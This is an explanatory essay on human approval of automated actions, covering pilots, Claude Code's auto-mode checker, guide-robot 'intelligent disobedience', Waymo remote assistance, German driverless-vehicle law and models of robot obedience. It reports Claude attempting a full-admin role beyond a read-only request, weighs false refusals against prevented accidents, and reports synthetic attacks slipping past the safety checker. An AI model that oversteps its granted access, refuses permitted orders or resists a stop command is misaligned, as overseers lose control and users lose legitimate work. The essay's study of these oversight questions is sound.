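An operator who must approve each action doesn't have to react quickly, but still has to recognise a bad proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots do this. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilots could have prevented by refusing consent or stepping in.

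The conflicts were of two kinds, which Olson and Sarter had defined earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong or impossible, as with an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an unwanted way.

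The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They had particular trouble detecting implementation conflicts, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

A change of runway shows why it is hard to catch actions that an automated system adds to the one a person approved. When a 757 pilot selects a new runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent, because a new runway often means approaching from the opposite direction. But if the new runway runs alongside the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those restrictions. Olson explains that pilots in automated cockpits tend to check the indications they expect to change, so they have no particular reason to check the altitude restrictions. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of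 the pilots who did open the page with the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Trust also made a difference. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The first result is easy to understand, since people may accept an instruction without much scrutiny if they consider its source reliable. The second is less obvious, but it suggests that distrusting a machine is not enough to find out what it is doing wrong.

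A mistaken approval can also delay the later correction. In the same line of simulator work, pilots whose system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically were less aware of their altitude and less likely to notice that a clearance to "descend" would make them climb. When the aircraft climbed, some of them looked for a fault in the autopilot. Consent had failed as a check, and because the pilots had followed the flight less closely, they were also less able to watch and step in.

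A second person may help less than expected. Olson reported that when both members of a crew must confirm an input, the second catches relatively few errors because both share the same picture of the situation. This weakens the case for two-person checks, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, because that case is strongest when the two people's errors are independent. If two people each err 10 per cent of the time, both would be wrong 1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but could both be wrong nearly 10 per cent of the time if they relied on the same misleading screen.

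The participants faced eight conflicts in eight flights, far more than a pilot normally would, which should, if anything, have made them more alert than usual. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the systems and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. Better displays might therefore make consent effective in some cases. Approval can still fail when the person has the wrong facts, as when a remote worker's mistaken answer let a Waymo car pass a stopped school bus.

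### A test with 1,053 people

Many people now routinely approve the actions of coding agents at work. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands for its user, and for a long time its default settings required the user to approve each action. Here the user is the operator and Claude Code is the local agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a separate automated checker reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval each time. In October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the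 default in most of its other Claude apps.

To compare the checker with human approval, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

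The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the checker blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported how many each caught alone, so readers can calculate how many both caught and how many neither did.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

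If either the person or the checker could veto a command, the two together would have caught 937 + 6 = 943, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the checker alone.

The people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed. At their average rate of 13.6 per cent, they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's. Some commands probably look harmless to both. The combined figure also assumes that people would behave the same way with a checker running. They might read more carefully if they saw only a few prompts, or less carefully if they thought the checker had already done the work.

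Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit therefore explains only part of the failure, because even fresh testers missed about five commands in six.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and benefits if users accept fewer interruptions. The testers also worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs. A developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully, although she would also have seen thousands of prompts over the months. The published results cover only dangerous commands. A checker that blocked every command would catch all of these and be useless, so the results don't show how much ordinary work auto mode disrupts.

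Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

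The checker can also be fooled. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the checker missed 12 per cent of them. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, the figure fell to 7 per cent. The attacks were a harsher test than ordinary traffic, so neither figure estimates how often the checker fails in daily use.

### What people do when they can choose

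Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove that they are careless, because nearly all the commands may be safe, but the evidence from the planted commands suggests that they approve out of habit.

Many users have also found ways to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Requiring approval for every action may therefore lead users to give blanket approval in advance.

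The earlier Anthropic study, published in February 2026, followed this change as people gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude's starting and stopping.

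Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving individual actions to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. But it acknowledged that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

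It is also unclear how many of the interruptions prevented harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rise from 5 to 9 per cent is therefore good evidence that experienced users are paying attention, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest last more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

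Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions direct the operator's attention to points where the agent is unsure, without prompting the operator at every step, but they don't help when the agent is confident and wrong.

### Plans, fewer prompts and automated checks

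Whether a prompt is worth showing depends on what it is likely to prevent. If p is the probability that an action is dangerous, c the probability that the operator catches it, H the harm it would do and k the cost of asking, then the prompt pays for itself when

p × c × H > k.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator catches 13.6 per cent of those, and each approval prompt takes her five seconds. If a mistake takes three hours to repair, a prompt saves about 1.5 seconds of work on average, which is less than the time it takes to answer. If a mistake would wipe a company's main database and take 1,000 hours to repair, the same prompt saves about eight minutes. A designer can make prompts more worthwhile by asking only when a mistake would take a long time to repair, or by presenting them in a way that helps the operator catch more of the dangerous actions.

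People may exercise better control by approving plans than by approving individual actions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code because it describes what the agent intends to do and arrives before the work begins, when changing course takes little work. However, people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

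Approving a plan also doesn't settle how the system will carry it out. The pilots Olson and Sarter studied had the most trouble when the instruction was sound but the automation did more than they expected, and a coding agent can also do more than expected. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Any sensible person would have approved the plan, but the checker blocked the action because it went beyond the request.

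Plan approval and automated checks therefore suit different errors. A person is well placed to reject a plan she doesn't want carried out at all, while a program can compare each of several hundred commands with her request without tiring. Anthropic's checker is also designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

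Prompting only for irreversible actions would greatly reduce the number of prompts. In the February study, only 0.8 per cent of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an operator would be asked to approve about 8 actions in 1,000, and would seldom reach the fiftieth prompt, where the testers' detection rate had fallen to 5 per cent. However, Claude classified the actions from limited context, and a harmful action that it mistook for a reversible one would go ahead without a prompt.

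Even with these safeguards, high-stakes changes still need human review. The checker let through 11 per cent of the planted commands, which may be tolerable for a scratch folder but hardly for a hospital's records. According to the formula, a prompt before a possible 1,000-hour disaster still saves about 20 seconds on average and takes five, even after the checker has removed 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and if the operator catches only 5 per cent of the rest. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on.

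To review a command properly, a person needs to see everything it will change, including anything she didn't ask for, and she needs enough time to look. She may also know something that no automated checker can find in the code, such as that a colleague is restoring a backup at that moment.

Whether a person should approve an action beforehand or watch and step in depends partly on whether they would have time to stop it. If an agent spends an hour drafting a report, a person can watch and stop it at any point, losing only some of the draft. But a command that erases the live database finishes before anyone can react, so the approval or automated block has to come before it runs.

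## The case for letting the local agent refuse guidance

Prior approval and close watching help little when the operator gives the dangerous order. A blind person who tells her guide dog to walk forward may not know that a car is turning into the street. Trainers teach the dog to stay put in that situation, and researchers call this intelligent disobedience. Supporters of a local veto want the machine acting as the local agent to be similarly able to refuse guidance that would hurt somebody.

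A guide dog's handler knows where she wants to go, but only the dog can see an approaching car. Giving the dog a veto lets the pair use both facts, because she still chooses the route and the dog only blocks steps that would put her in danger. A delivery robot is in the dog's position when it detects a cyclist behind a van and its operator sees only the van.

Most work on cooperative AI assumes that an agent should follow its instructions as well as it can. Mirsky argued that strict obedience limits what the agent can contribute. Her examples include medical software that alerts a doctor to what looks like a wrong dose, and a remotely operated robot that detects an obstacle its operator doesn't know about.

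### Five steps before a refusal

Mirsky's account rests on a model that she and the computer scientist Peter Stone published in 2021, in a paper on robotic guide dogs. It divides the reasoning behind a refusal into five steps. Suppose a guide robot is standing at a kerb when its handler tells it to go forward:

1. Global objectives: the robot has standing goals that apply to every trip, such as keeping the handler safe.
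2. Local objectives: it works out what she wants at the moment, which is to reach the pharmacy on the other side.
3. Plan recognition: it infers how she means to get there. "Forward" at this spot probably means that she intends to cross here.
4. Consistency check: it compares the plan with both sets of objectives. Cars are coming fast and there is no signal, so the plan would get her to the pharmacy but conflicts with keeping her safe.
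5. Mediation: it decides what to do about the conflict. It can suggest another route, ask her what she meant or, if necessary, override the command.

Earlier researchers had studied a narrower problem called command rejection. In 2015, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz described a procedure for a robot to evaluate a single order and explain why it would not carry it out. Mirsky's version also covers the plan that the order serves. In her example, the next turn is safe, but the route later leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. A robot that recognises the plan can propose a different route at once, instead of refusing to move when they reach the road.

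Looking further ahead also gives the robot more ways to be wrong. It can check a single step if it knows what is in front of it, but to check a plan it has to guess what the handler intends, and she may have wanted only to sit on a bench round the corner. If the robot gets each of steps 2 to 4 right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 86 per cent of the time. A wrong guess may matter little if the robot asks her a question, but if it refuses, she is left standing on the pavement for no reason.

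Mirsky matched the forms of disobedience to her six levels of autonomy. Her examples give the machines very different powers.

| Level | Mirsky's example of disobedience | What the machine does to the person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A factory arm stops because its motor is faulty | Nothing deliberate; it only looks like disobedience |
| 1 | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion | Replaces it |
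| 2 | A robotic vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in its path | Blocks it |
| 3 | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding | Halts it |
| 4 | A warehouse robot takes a route through a restricted zone in an emergency | Breaks a standing limit |
| 5 | A digital farm manager switches the farm to a completely different crop | Abandons the mission |

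A local refusal, such as a guide dog's refusal at the kerb, belongs at level 2. The argument that the local agent has information the human lacks supports the vacuum cleaner much better than the grammar checker, although the checker has less autonomy. To block an action, a machine needs to be right about one danger, but to substitute its own action, it also needs to be right that the substitute is better. The grammar checker's correction may not be better, since the lawyer may have dismissed it because the odd wording was deliberate.

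Most of the machines Mirsky found that override their operators are used for navigation on land, in the air or under water. She attributed this to navigation's clear goals, well-defined rules and reliable sensor data. Surgery, education and mental health lack these advantages, and she noted that designers in such fields tend to favor compliance when in doubt.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

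Hornig and Mirsky model a guide dog and its handler as a game between a follower and a leader. The handler leads by making proposals, and the dog can only obey or refuse each one. The game ends when the pair reach the goal or the handler comes to harm.

There are three types of action. A goal action leads directly to the goal, a harmful action injures the leader, and any other action moves the pair along without doing either. The follower can tell all three types apart, but the leader can recognise only goal actions and cannot distinguish between the other two types.

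Hornig and Mirsky also wrote a version of the game for training software, with these payoffs:

| Proposed action | If the follower obeys | If the follower disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Leader +1, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |
| Harmful | Leader −1, follower −1 | Leader 0, follower +1 |
| Other | Leader 0, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |

With only one step to play, the table shows that the follower does best by refusing harmful actions and obeying everything else. If a goal action is available, the leader proposes it, the follower obeys, and the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 0. If none is available, the leader gets 0 whatever she proposes, because the follower blocks every harmful action and the harmless ones don't reach the goal.

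The leader therefore does as well as possible, even though the follower has the final say on every move. The follower also needs no reward for reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky saw this as a practical advantage because an engineer could build a safety system that watches only for danger and has no information about the destination.

The result depends partly on defining a goal action as one that is always safe and that the leader always recognises. In the game, the leader can therefore be ignorant only about earlier moves. At a real kerb, the step that takes the handler to her destination may also put her in front of a car, and she may order it with complete confidence.

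### Safety traps

In a longer game, the pair can enter what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the set. The leader can keep proposing moves forever. The follower prevents harm by blocking the harmful ones, but the pair never reach the goal.

Suppose a delivery robot enters a yard through a one-way gate, and the only way out is onto a fast road. The operator repeatedly orders it onto the road, and it refuses each time. The robot is right to refuse, but it remains stuck in the yard and the groceries aren't delivered.

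The follower earns 1 for each correct refusal and nothing for a delivery, so it prefers the yard. Hornig and Mirsky answer that the leader can pressure it by repeatedly proposing a goal action when one is available. The follower then loses 1 for each refusal, so it does better to obey. They conclude that, under optimal play, the pair reach the goal in finite time whenever a route to it exists.

The pressure works well on the last step, which the operator can recognise, but less well on earlier steps. Suppose the robot is outside the yard. A left turn leads to a street from which the next move reaches the customer, and a right turn leads through the gate. Both turns are harmless and neither completes the delivery, so the operator can't tell them apart. If she orders a left turn and the robot obeys, it ends the trip with 0. If it refuses, it loses 1, but she may then try the right turn. Once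 inside the yard, the robot regains the point the first time she orders it onto the road, and it has a net gain after the second.

She has no good way to detect this. A refusal is supposed to mean danger, so trying the other turn is the sensible response. She could repeat every refused order until the robot obeys, but if the order really is harmful, the robot will collect a point each time and never move.

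Changing one payoff removes the incentive. If a correct refusal earns 0 instead of 1, the follower still does better to refuse a harmful action, because it would lose 1 by obeying, and it still loses 1 for refusing a harmless one. The robot then loses a point for refusing the left turn and can never win it back. The pair could still enter the yard by accident, because a follower that gains nothing from the delivery has no reason to warn the operator about the gate. The mediation step in Mirsky's earlier model would help, since it lets the robot suggest the left turn. Hornig and Mirsky left richer moves of this kind to extensions of the game.

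They also assumed that the follower never makes a mistake and that the surroundings never change, and acknowledged that neither is true of real machines. Errors make a safety trap dangerous as well as useless. A robot that obeys one harmful order in 100, on average, has a 63 per cent chance of obeying at least one of 100 such orders. A robot that can only refuse needs some other way out of the yard, such as a person to fetch it.

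### How many false refusals an avoided accident costs

A machine that refuses dangerous orders will also refuse some safe ones. An invented example shows how the numbers can work out.

Suppose an operator deals with 10,000 situations, of which 100 are hazardous. She recognises 90 of the hazards and wrongly orders the machine to move in the other 10. The machine refuses 9 of those 10 orders. In the 9,900 safe situations she correctly orders it to move, but it refuses 5 per cent of these orders, or 495. If every dangerous order that the machine obeys causes an accident, the veto reduces accidents from 10 to 1. There are 495 ÷ 9 = 55 false refusals for each accident prevented.

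That trade-off may be worthwhile. If each false refusal delays a delivery by five minutes, preventing one accident takes about four and a half hours of delay, which is easy to justify if the accident would have broken somebody's leg. The veto is harder to justify if refusing is itself dangerous. If one false refusal in 100 leaves the machine stopped where another vehicle hits it, the veto would cause about 5 collisions while preventing 9 accidents.

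The bargain also depends on how often the machine is right when the operator is wrong.

| Machine | Dangerous orders refused | False refusals | False refusals per accident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 of 10 | 495 | 55 |
| Catches half of the operator's errors | 5 of 10 | 495 | 99 |
| Shares all of the operator's errors | 0 of 10 | 495 | No accidents prevented |
| As described, but refuses only 0.5 per cent of safe orders | 9 of 10 | About 50 | 5.5 |

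A machine that misses the same hazards as the operator prevents no accidents but still wrongly refuses safe orders. Such a machine could detect 90 of 100 hazards in a test, but the 10 it misses may be exactly the 10 that the operator misses. To find out whether a veto works, testers have to use situations in which people give the wrong order.

The operator and the robot are likely to make the same errors when they rely on the same cameras. Glare that hides a cyclist from the robot's software may also hide him from the operator watching the video. A guide dog is valuable because it sees independently of its handler. A robot has a similar advantage if it has a radar or laser sensor whose readings don't reach the operator's screen, or if it can react to something that happened after the last video frame she saw.

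Operators' reactions could weaken the veto. In the example, only 9 of the 504 refusals the operator sees are justified, fewer than 2 per cent. She may reasonably conclude that the machine is oversensitive and send each order again. If the second order overrides the refusal, she will override the 9 good refusals along with the 495 bad ones, and the veto will have achieved nothing.

Mirsky was also concerned that a refusal that contradicts a person's intuition may reduce her trust in the machine, even when the machine was right. An explanation could help, such as a picture of the cyclist with the time the sensor detected him. Mirsky cited a study by Vered and colleagues in which operators performed better when they could ask for information as needed than when the system gave them a fixed sequence of explanations.

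### Robotaxis that can reject advice

Waymo has built a form of local refusal into its robotaxi service. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, the car sends a question to a remote assistant. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, view a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and rewind the recording to see what led up to the question.

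Waymo's example is a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The car asks which lane the cones are meant to close, and the assistant answers. An assistant can influence the car's path in several ways, from least to most direct:

- tell it that a lane is closed;
- ask it to use a particular lane;
- propose a path for it to consider.

The car keeps using its own sensors while it waits for the remote assistant's answer and after the answer arrives, since cones may move or a pedestrian may step out in the meantime. It may stop despite the assistant's input if its software calculates that stopping is safest. Sometimes it can then set off again by itself, and sometimes a roadside team has to retrieve it, so a car that keeps refusing to move doesn't have to stay stuck.

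Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants' answers as advice that the driving system can use or reject. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. If every car were on the road and each question took an assistant one minute, 70 assistants could answer 4,200 questions an hour, or 1.4 per car. Staffing therefore sets a rough upper limit on how much help the cars can get, but they could be getting far less.

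*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven American companies the office questioned said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality or posed a safety risk. None of the seven would disclose how often its remote assistants step in. Without that figure, and without data on how often the advice is wrong and how often the cars reject it, nobody outside the companies can work out how many accidents these vetoes prevent or how often the cars refuse good advice.

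The design also has a weakness, because the car asks for help when its own information is inadequate and so is often poorly placed to check the answer. If its software can't tell whether a traffic light is red or green and the assistant answers "green", the software may have no way to tell that the answer is wrong, though it can still brake for a crossing car that it detects. In January 2024, a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, but no injuries were reported. In a later case, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after receiving a wrong answer.

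Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, described the red-light case to support a broader objection. *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists the decisions an assistant might make: whether a shape is a person or an optical illusion, when to take a turn at a crowded junction, and whether to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction. Koopman argued that making such decisions amounts to driving, whether or not the assistant has a steering wheel, because a wrong one can hurt other road users.

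Koopman made the point again in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, after Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that an assistant's information was "just one additional input". He replied that an accelerator pedal is also just one input among many to the computer that controls a modern car's wheels. He suggested that a Waymo car asking for help might revert for a few tens of seconds to SAE Level 2 driver assistance, in which a human must supervise the system, before returning to Level 4, in which the system needs no human driver within its operating area.

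The newsletter Changing Lanes compared remote assistance to air traffic control. Remote assistants do not steer the car, and if their guidance doesn't match what the car detects, the car can ask for clarification or refuse the guidance and stay in its safe state.

Remote guidance can be advice or, in effect, a decision, depending on the question. An assistant who suggests a path round some cones is giving advice that the car can check against its sensors. If the car cannot make out the colour of a traffic light, an assistant who tells it the colour has in effect decided whether it enters the junction. The car still has the right to refuse, but it has no grounds for doing so.

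Koopman was mainly concerned with blame. If the computer is officially responsible for safety, a person can give advice that causes a crash without being answerable for it, and a computer can't be answerable for anything. He wanted the manufacturer to be responsible, so that when an assistant gives bad advice, the computer counts as being at fault for accepting it. That rule would give companies a reason to make their vetoes effective, but it might also encourage them to refuse too much guidance, since passengers bear most of the delay. He strongly advised against putting the main blame on individual assistants, because he thought this would let companies sacrifice an employee for a fault in the system.

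### A duty to refuse in German law

German law requires a driverless vehicle to be able to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. The rule is part of sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act, which came into force on 28 July 2021 (Kleemann and Arzt, *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, 2021). These sections allow driverless vehicles to operate in areas that the authorities have approved. The law's explanatory memorandum mentions shuttle buses and goods transport as examples (Library of Congress, 2021).

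Each vehicle has a Technical Supervision, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and clear it to carry out particular manoeuvres but does not drive it. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises the approach as "no driver" and "no remote driving". Germany permitted remote driving separately, in a 2025 ordinance.

The Act refers repeatedly to a minimal-risk state, in which the vehicle has come to a standstill in the safest possible place and switched on its hazard lights. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, sets out what the vehicle's equipment must be able to do. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the vehicle could pass it only by crossing a solid white line:

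1. The vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it puts itself into the minimal-risk state.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the Technical Supervision and sends her data with which to judge the situation.
3. If she specifies a manoeuvre, the vehicle checks it.
4. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, for example because a cyclist is coming the other way, the vehicle does not carry it out and goes into the minimal-risk state instead.

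The human supervisor must also assess any manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, and she is required to clear it only if the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), a committee report on the bill, contains the wording of this duty. The vehicle therefore passes the lorry only if neither the supervisor nor its own software finds the manoeuvre dangerous, an example of the rule that either may stop.

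Waymo told Senator Markey that its system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate", whereas the German provision covers only manoeuvres that would endanger people. It does not cover a manoeuvre that would only scratch a bollard, although other requirements, such as accident avoidance, may still apply. After refusing, a vehicle under the German provision must enter the minimal-risk state. A Waymo car controls its own driving throughout and may continue with a different plan, so it has more than a veto.

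Narrow grounds should reduce false refusals, but they don't guarantee it. The software still has to predict whether a manoeuvre would endanger anybody, and a cautious manufacturer could set the threshold so low that a distant pedestrian triggers a refusal. There is also little experience to go by. The research service reported in May 2026 that neither Level 4 vehicles nor the less automated Level 3 vehicles had reached German roads in significant numbers.

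German law also assigns responsibility more clearly than the American arrangements that Koopman criticised. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for damage regardless of fault, and a technical defect does not normally excuse the keeper. The Technical Supervision is personally liable only for negligent or deliberate breaches of her duties. A victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without first proving whether the person or the software made the mistake.

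### Refusing to act and refusing to stop

The German list that requires the vehicle to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre also requires that the Technical Supervision can deactivate the vehicle at any time. The parliamentary committee extended this power to the passengers. The provision makes no exception for when the software calculates that driving on would be safer, so the vehicle may refuse an instruction to move but not an instruction to stop.

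The arguments for intelligent disobedience require only that the local agent be able to refuse to move. In Hornig and Mirsky's game, disobeying always leaves the pair where they are. The leader has no stop command, so the proof that she can trust a disobedient follower doesn't cover one that keeps walking after she tells it to halt. The guide dog and vacuum cleaner examples also involve refusing to move.

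Some of Mirsky's examples at higher levels do go further. If a warehouse robot enters a restricted zone in an emergency, a supervisor might order it to stop, and Mirsky's scale doesn't determine which of them prevails. She wrote that human designers should retain ultimate control over an AI's actions, but she described control over design choices, such as the threshold at which a surgical robot may act by itself in an emergency. The designer may be unavailable when the robot crosses that threshold, so the person on duty needs her own stop command.

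The distinction also limits what an attacker can do. Mirsky warned that people might exploit a system's capacity to disobey, much as users get language models to ignore their safety rules by presenting a harmful request as fiction. An attacker who fools a delivery robot into detecting a child in the road can make it refuse to move, which is a nuisance. If the robot could also refuse to stop, an attacker who fooled it into classifying a stop as dangerous could keep it moving against its operator's command.

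Designers have to define a stop by its effect, because the wording of an order can mislead. "Stop braking" makes a car on a hill start rolling, and "stop the pump" may deprive a patient of a drug. A machine that had to obey every order containing the word "stop" could not refuse such orders when they were dangerous. The German Act avoids this problem by requiring a deactivated vehicle to bring itself into the minimal-risk state, whoever gives the command.

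A command to stop in the safest possible place leaves the car some judgement even while it obeys. If the command arrives when the car is on a railway crossing, the safest place to stop is beyond the tracks, so the car has to keep moving for a few seconds. During that time, the operator may be unable to tell whether it is looking for a safe place or ignoring her. A designer can reduce this doubt by having the car confirm the command at once, show where it intends to stop, and cut its own power if it has not stopped within a fixed distance.

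## The case for obedience that depends on who is likelier to be right

A guide dog refuses an order because it has seen a car that its handler has not. People can also give bad orders when they have all the facts. A delivery robot's operator may see the same map as the software and mean to send the robot north, but click on the street to the south.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied mistakes of this kind. They argue that a robot should infer from a person's orders what she wants and sometimes act on that instead of the order itself, but that it should err on the side of obedience while its model of her may be wrong. In their example, a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant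 Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a machine that always does as it is asked may be unsafe, but that machines also make mistakes, so operators should sometimes reject a machine's refusal.

The robot in the 2017 model can replace the action the operator ordered with a different one, which is more power than a veto. The model also treats an order to stop like any other order.

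### A person who is usually right

In each round of the model, the operator orders an action, and the robot carries out that action or a different one. Both see the same situation and benefit from the same outcome. Only the operator knows how much she cares about each feature of an action, such as its speed or how much it shakes the groceries, so the robot has to infer this from her orders.

Milli and her co-authors assume that the operator is noisily rational, which means that she can order any action but is more likely to order a better one. If Q(a) is the value to her of action a, including whatever follows from it, then

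P(she orders a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/β).

β measures how erratically the person gives orders. When β is close to 0, she almost always gives the best order, and when it is very large, she chooses almost at random.

Suppose the north street is worth 4 and the south street 0, with β = 2. The two terms are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, so she orders the robot north with probability 7.39/8.39, or 88 per cent. A robot that always obeys earns an average of 0.88 × 4 = 3.52. A robot that follows its own estimate of the better street earns an average of 4 × the probability that its estimate is right, so it does better than the obedient robot only if it is right more than 88 per cent of the time.

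The robot can become more accurate than the person it learns from by combining several of her orders. If the same choice comes up three times and her mistakes are independent, the street she names most often is the better one 96 per cent of the time, so following the majority on the third trip earns 3.84 on average. But if she misreads the same label on the map every time, combining her orders does not correct the mistake.

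The formula also ties her reliability to the stakes. With β still at 2:

| Difference in value between the two streets | Chance of the right order | Average loss from obeying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 55% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.48 |
| 12 | 99.8% | 0.03 |

In the noisily rational model, people hardly ever make disastrous mistakes, so a robot that relied on it would trust an order most when a mistake would do the most damage. Real people can be much less reliable when it matters. Most testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code approved a dangerous command, though their own files were not at risk.

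### What blind obedience gives up

Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the autonomy advantage as the average extra value it obtains compared with always following orders. On the third trip in the example, the robot that follows the majority has an obedience of about 90 per cent and an autonomy advantage of 3.84 − 3.52 = 0.32. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience.

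Their first theorem describes the best possible robot, which takes the action with the highest average value across everything the operator might want, weighting each possibility by its probability given her orders so far. This robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, because it could always choose to obey.

According to the third theorem, the best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she never makes mistakes, her latest order is the best one under every account of her wishes that fits her past orders, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can learn what she wants from a long enough record of her orders and then correct some of her mistakes. In the long run, it follows her only when her order is the best available. In the example, it obeys 88 per cent of the time and gains an advantage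 of 0.48.

The robot can gain more when the operator is more erratic, but it needs more orders to do so. When β rises from 2 to 4, she gives the right order only 73 per cent of the time, and the greatest possible advantage rises from 0.48 to 1.08. After three orders, the majority rule achieves only about a third of the maximum when β is 4, compared with two-thirds when β is 2.

### Giving the first order the benefit of the doubt

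A new robot has few orders to learn from, and its designers may want it to obey at first. The fourth theorem concerns a robot that uses maximum likelihood, a simpler method of inference. This robot ignores any beliefs it started with and adopts whichever wishes would make the human's orders so far most probable. After one order, those are wishes under which the order was right, so the robot obeys. Milli and her co-authors proved that it will follow the first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of the human's wishes would. The theoretically best robot might not, because strong prior beliefs can outweigh one order.

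There is one exception. Suppose a robot can travel at 2, 4 or 6 miles per hour, and its software allows only for the operator liking or disliking speed. The best speed is 6 if she likes speed and 2 if she dislikes it. No degree of liking or disliking makes 4 the single best choice, so the robot will not obey an order to travel at 4, even if it is her first order.

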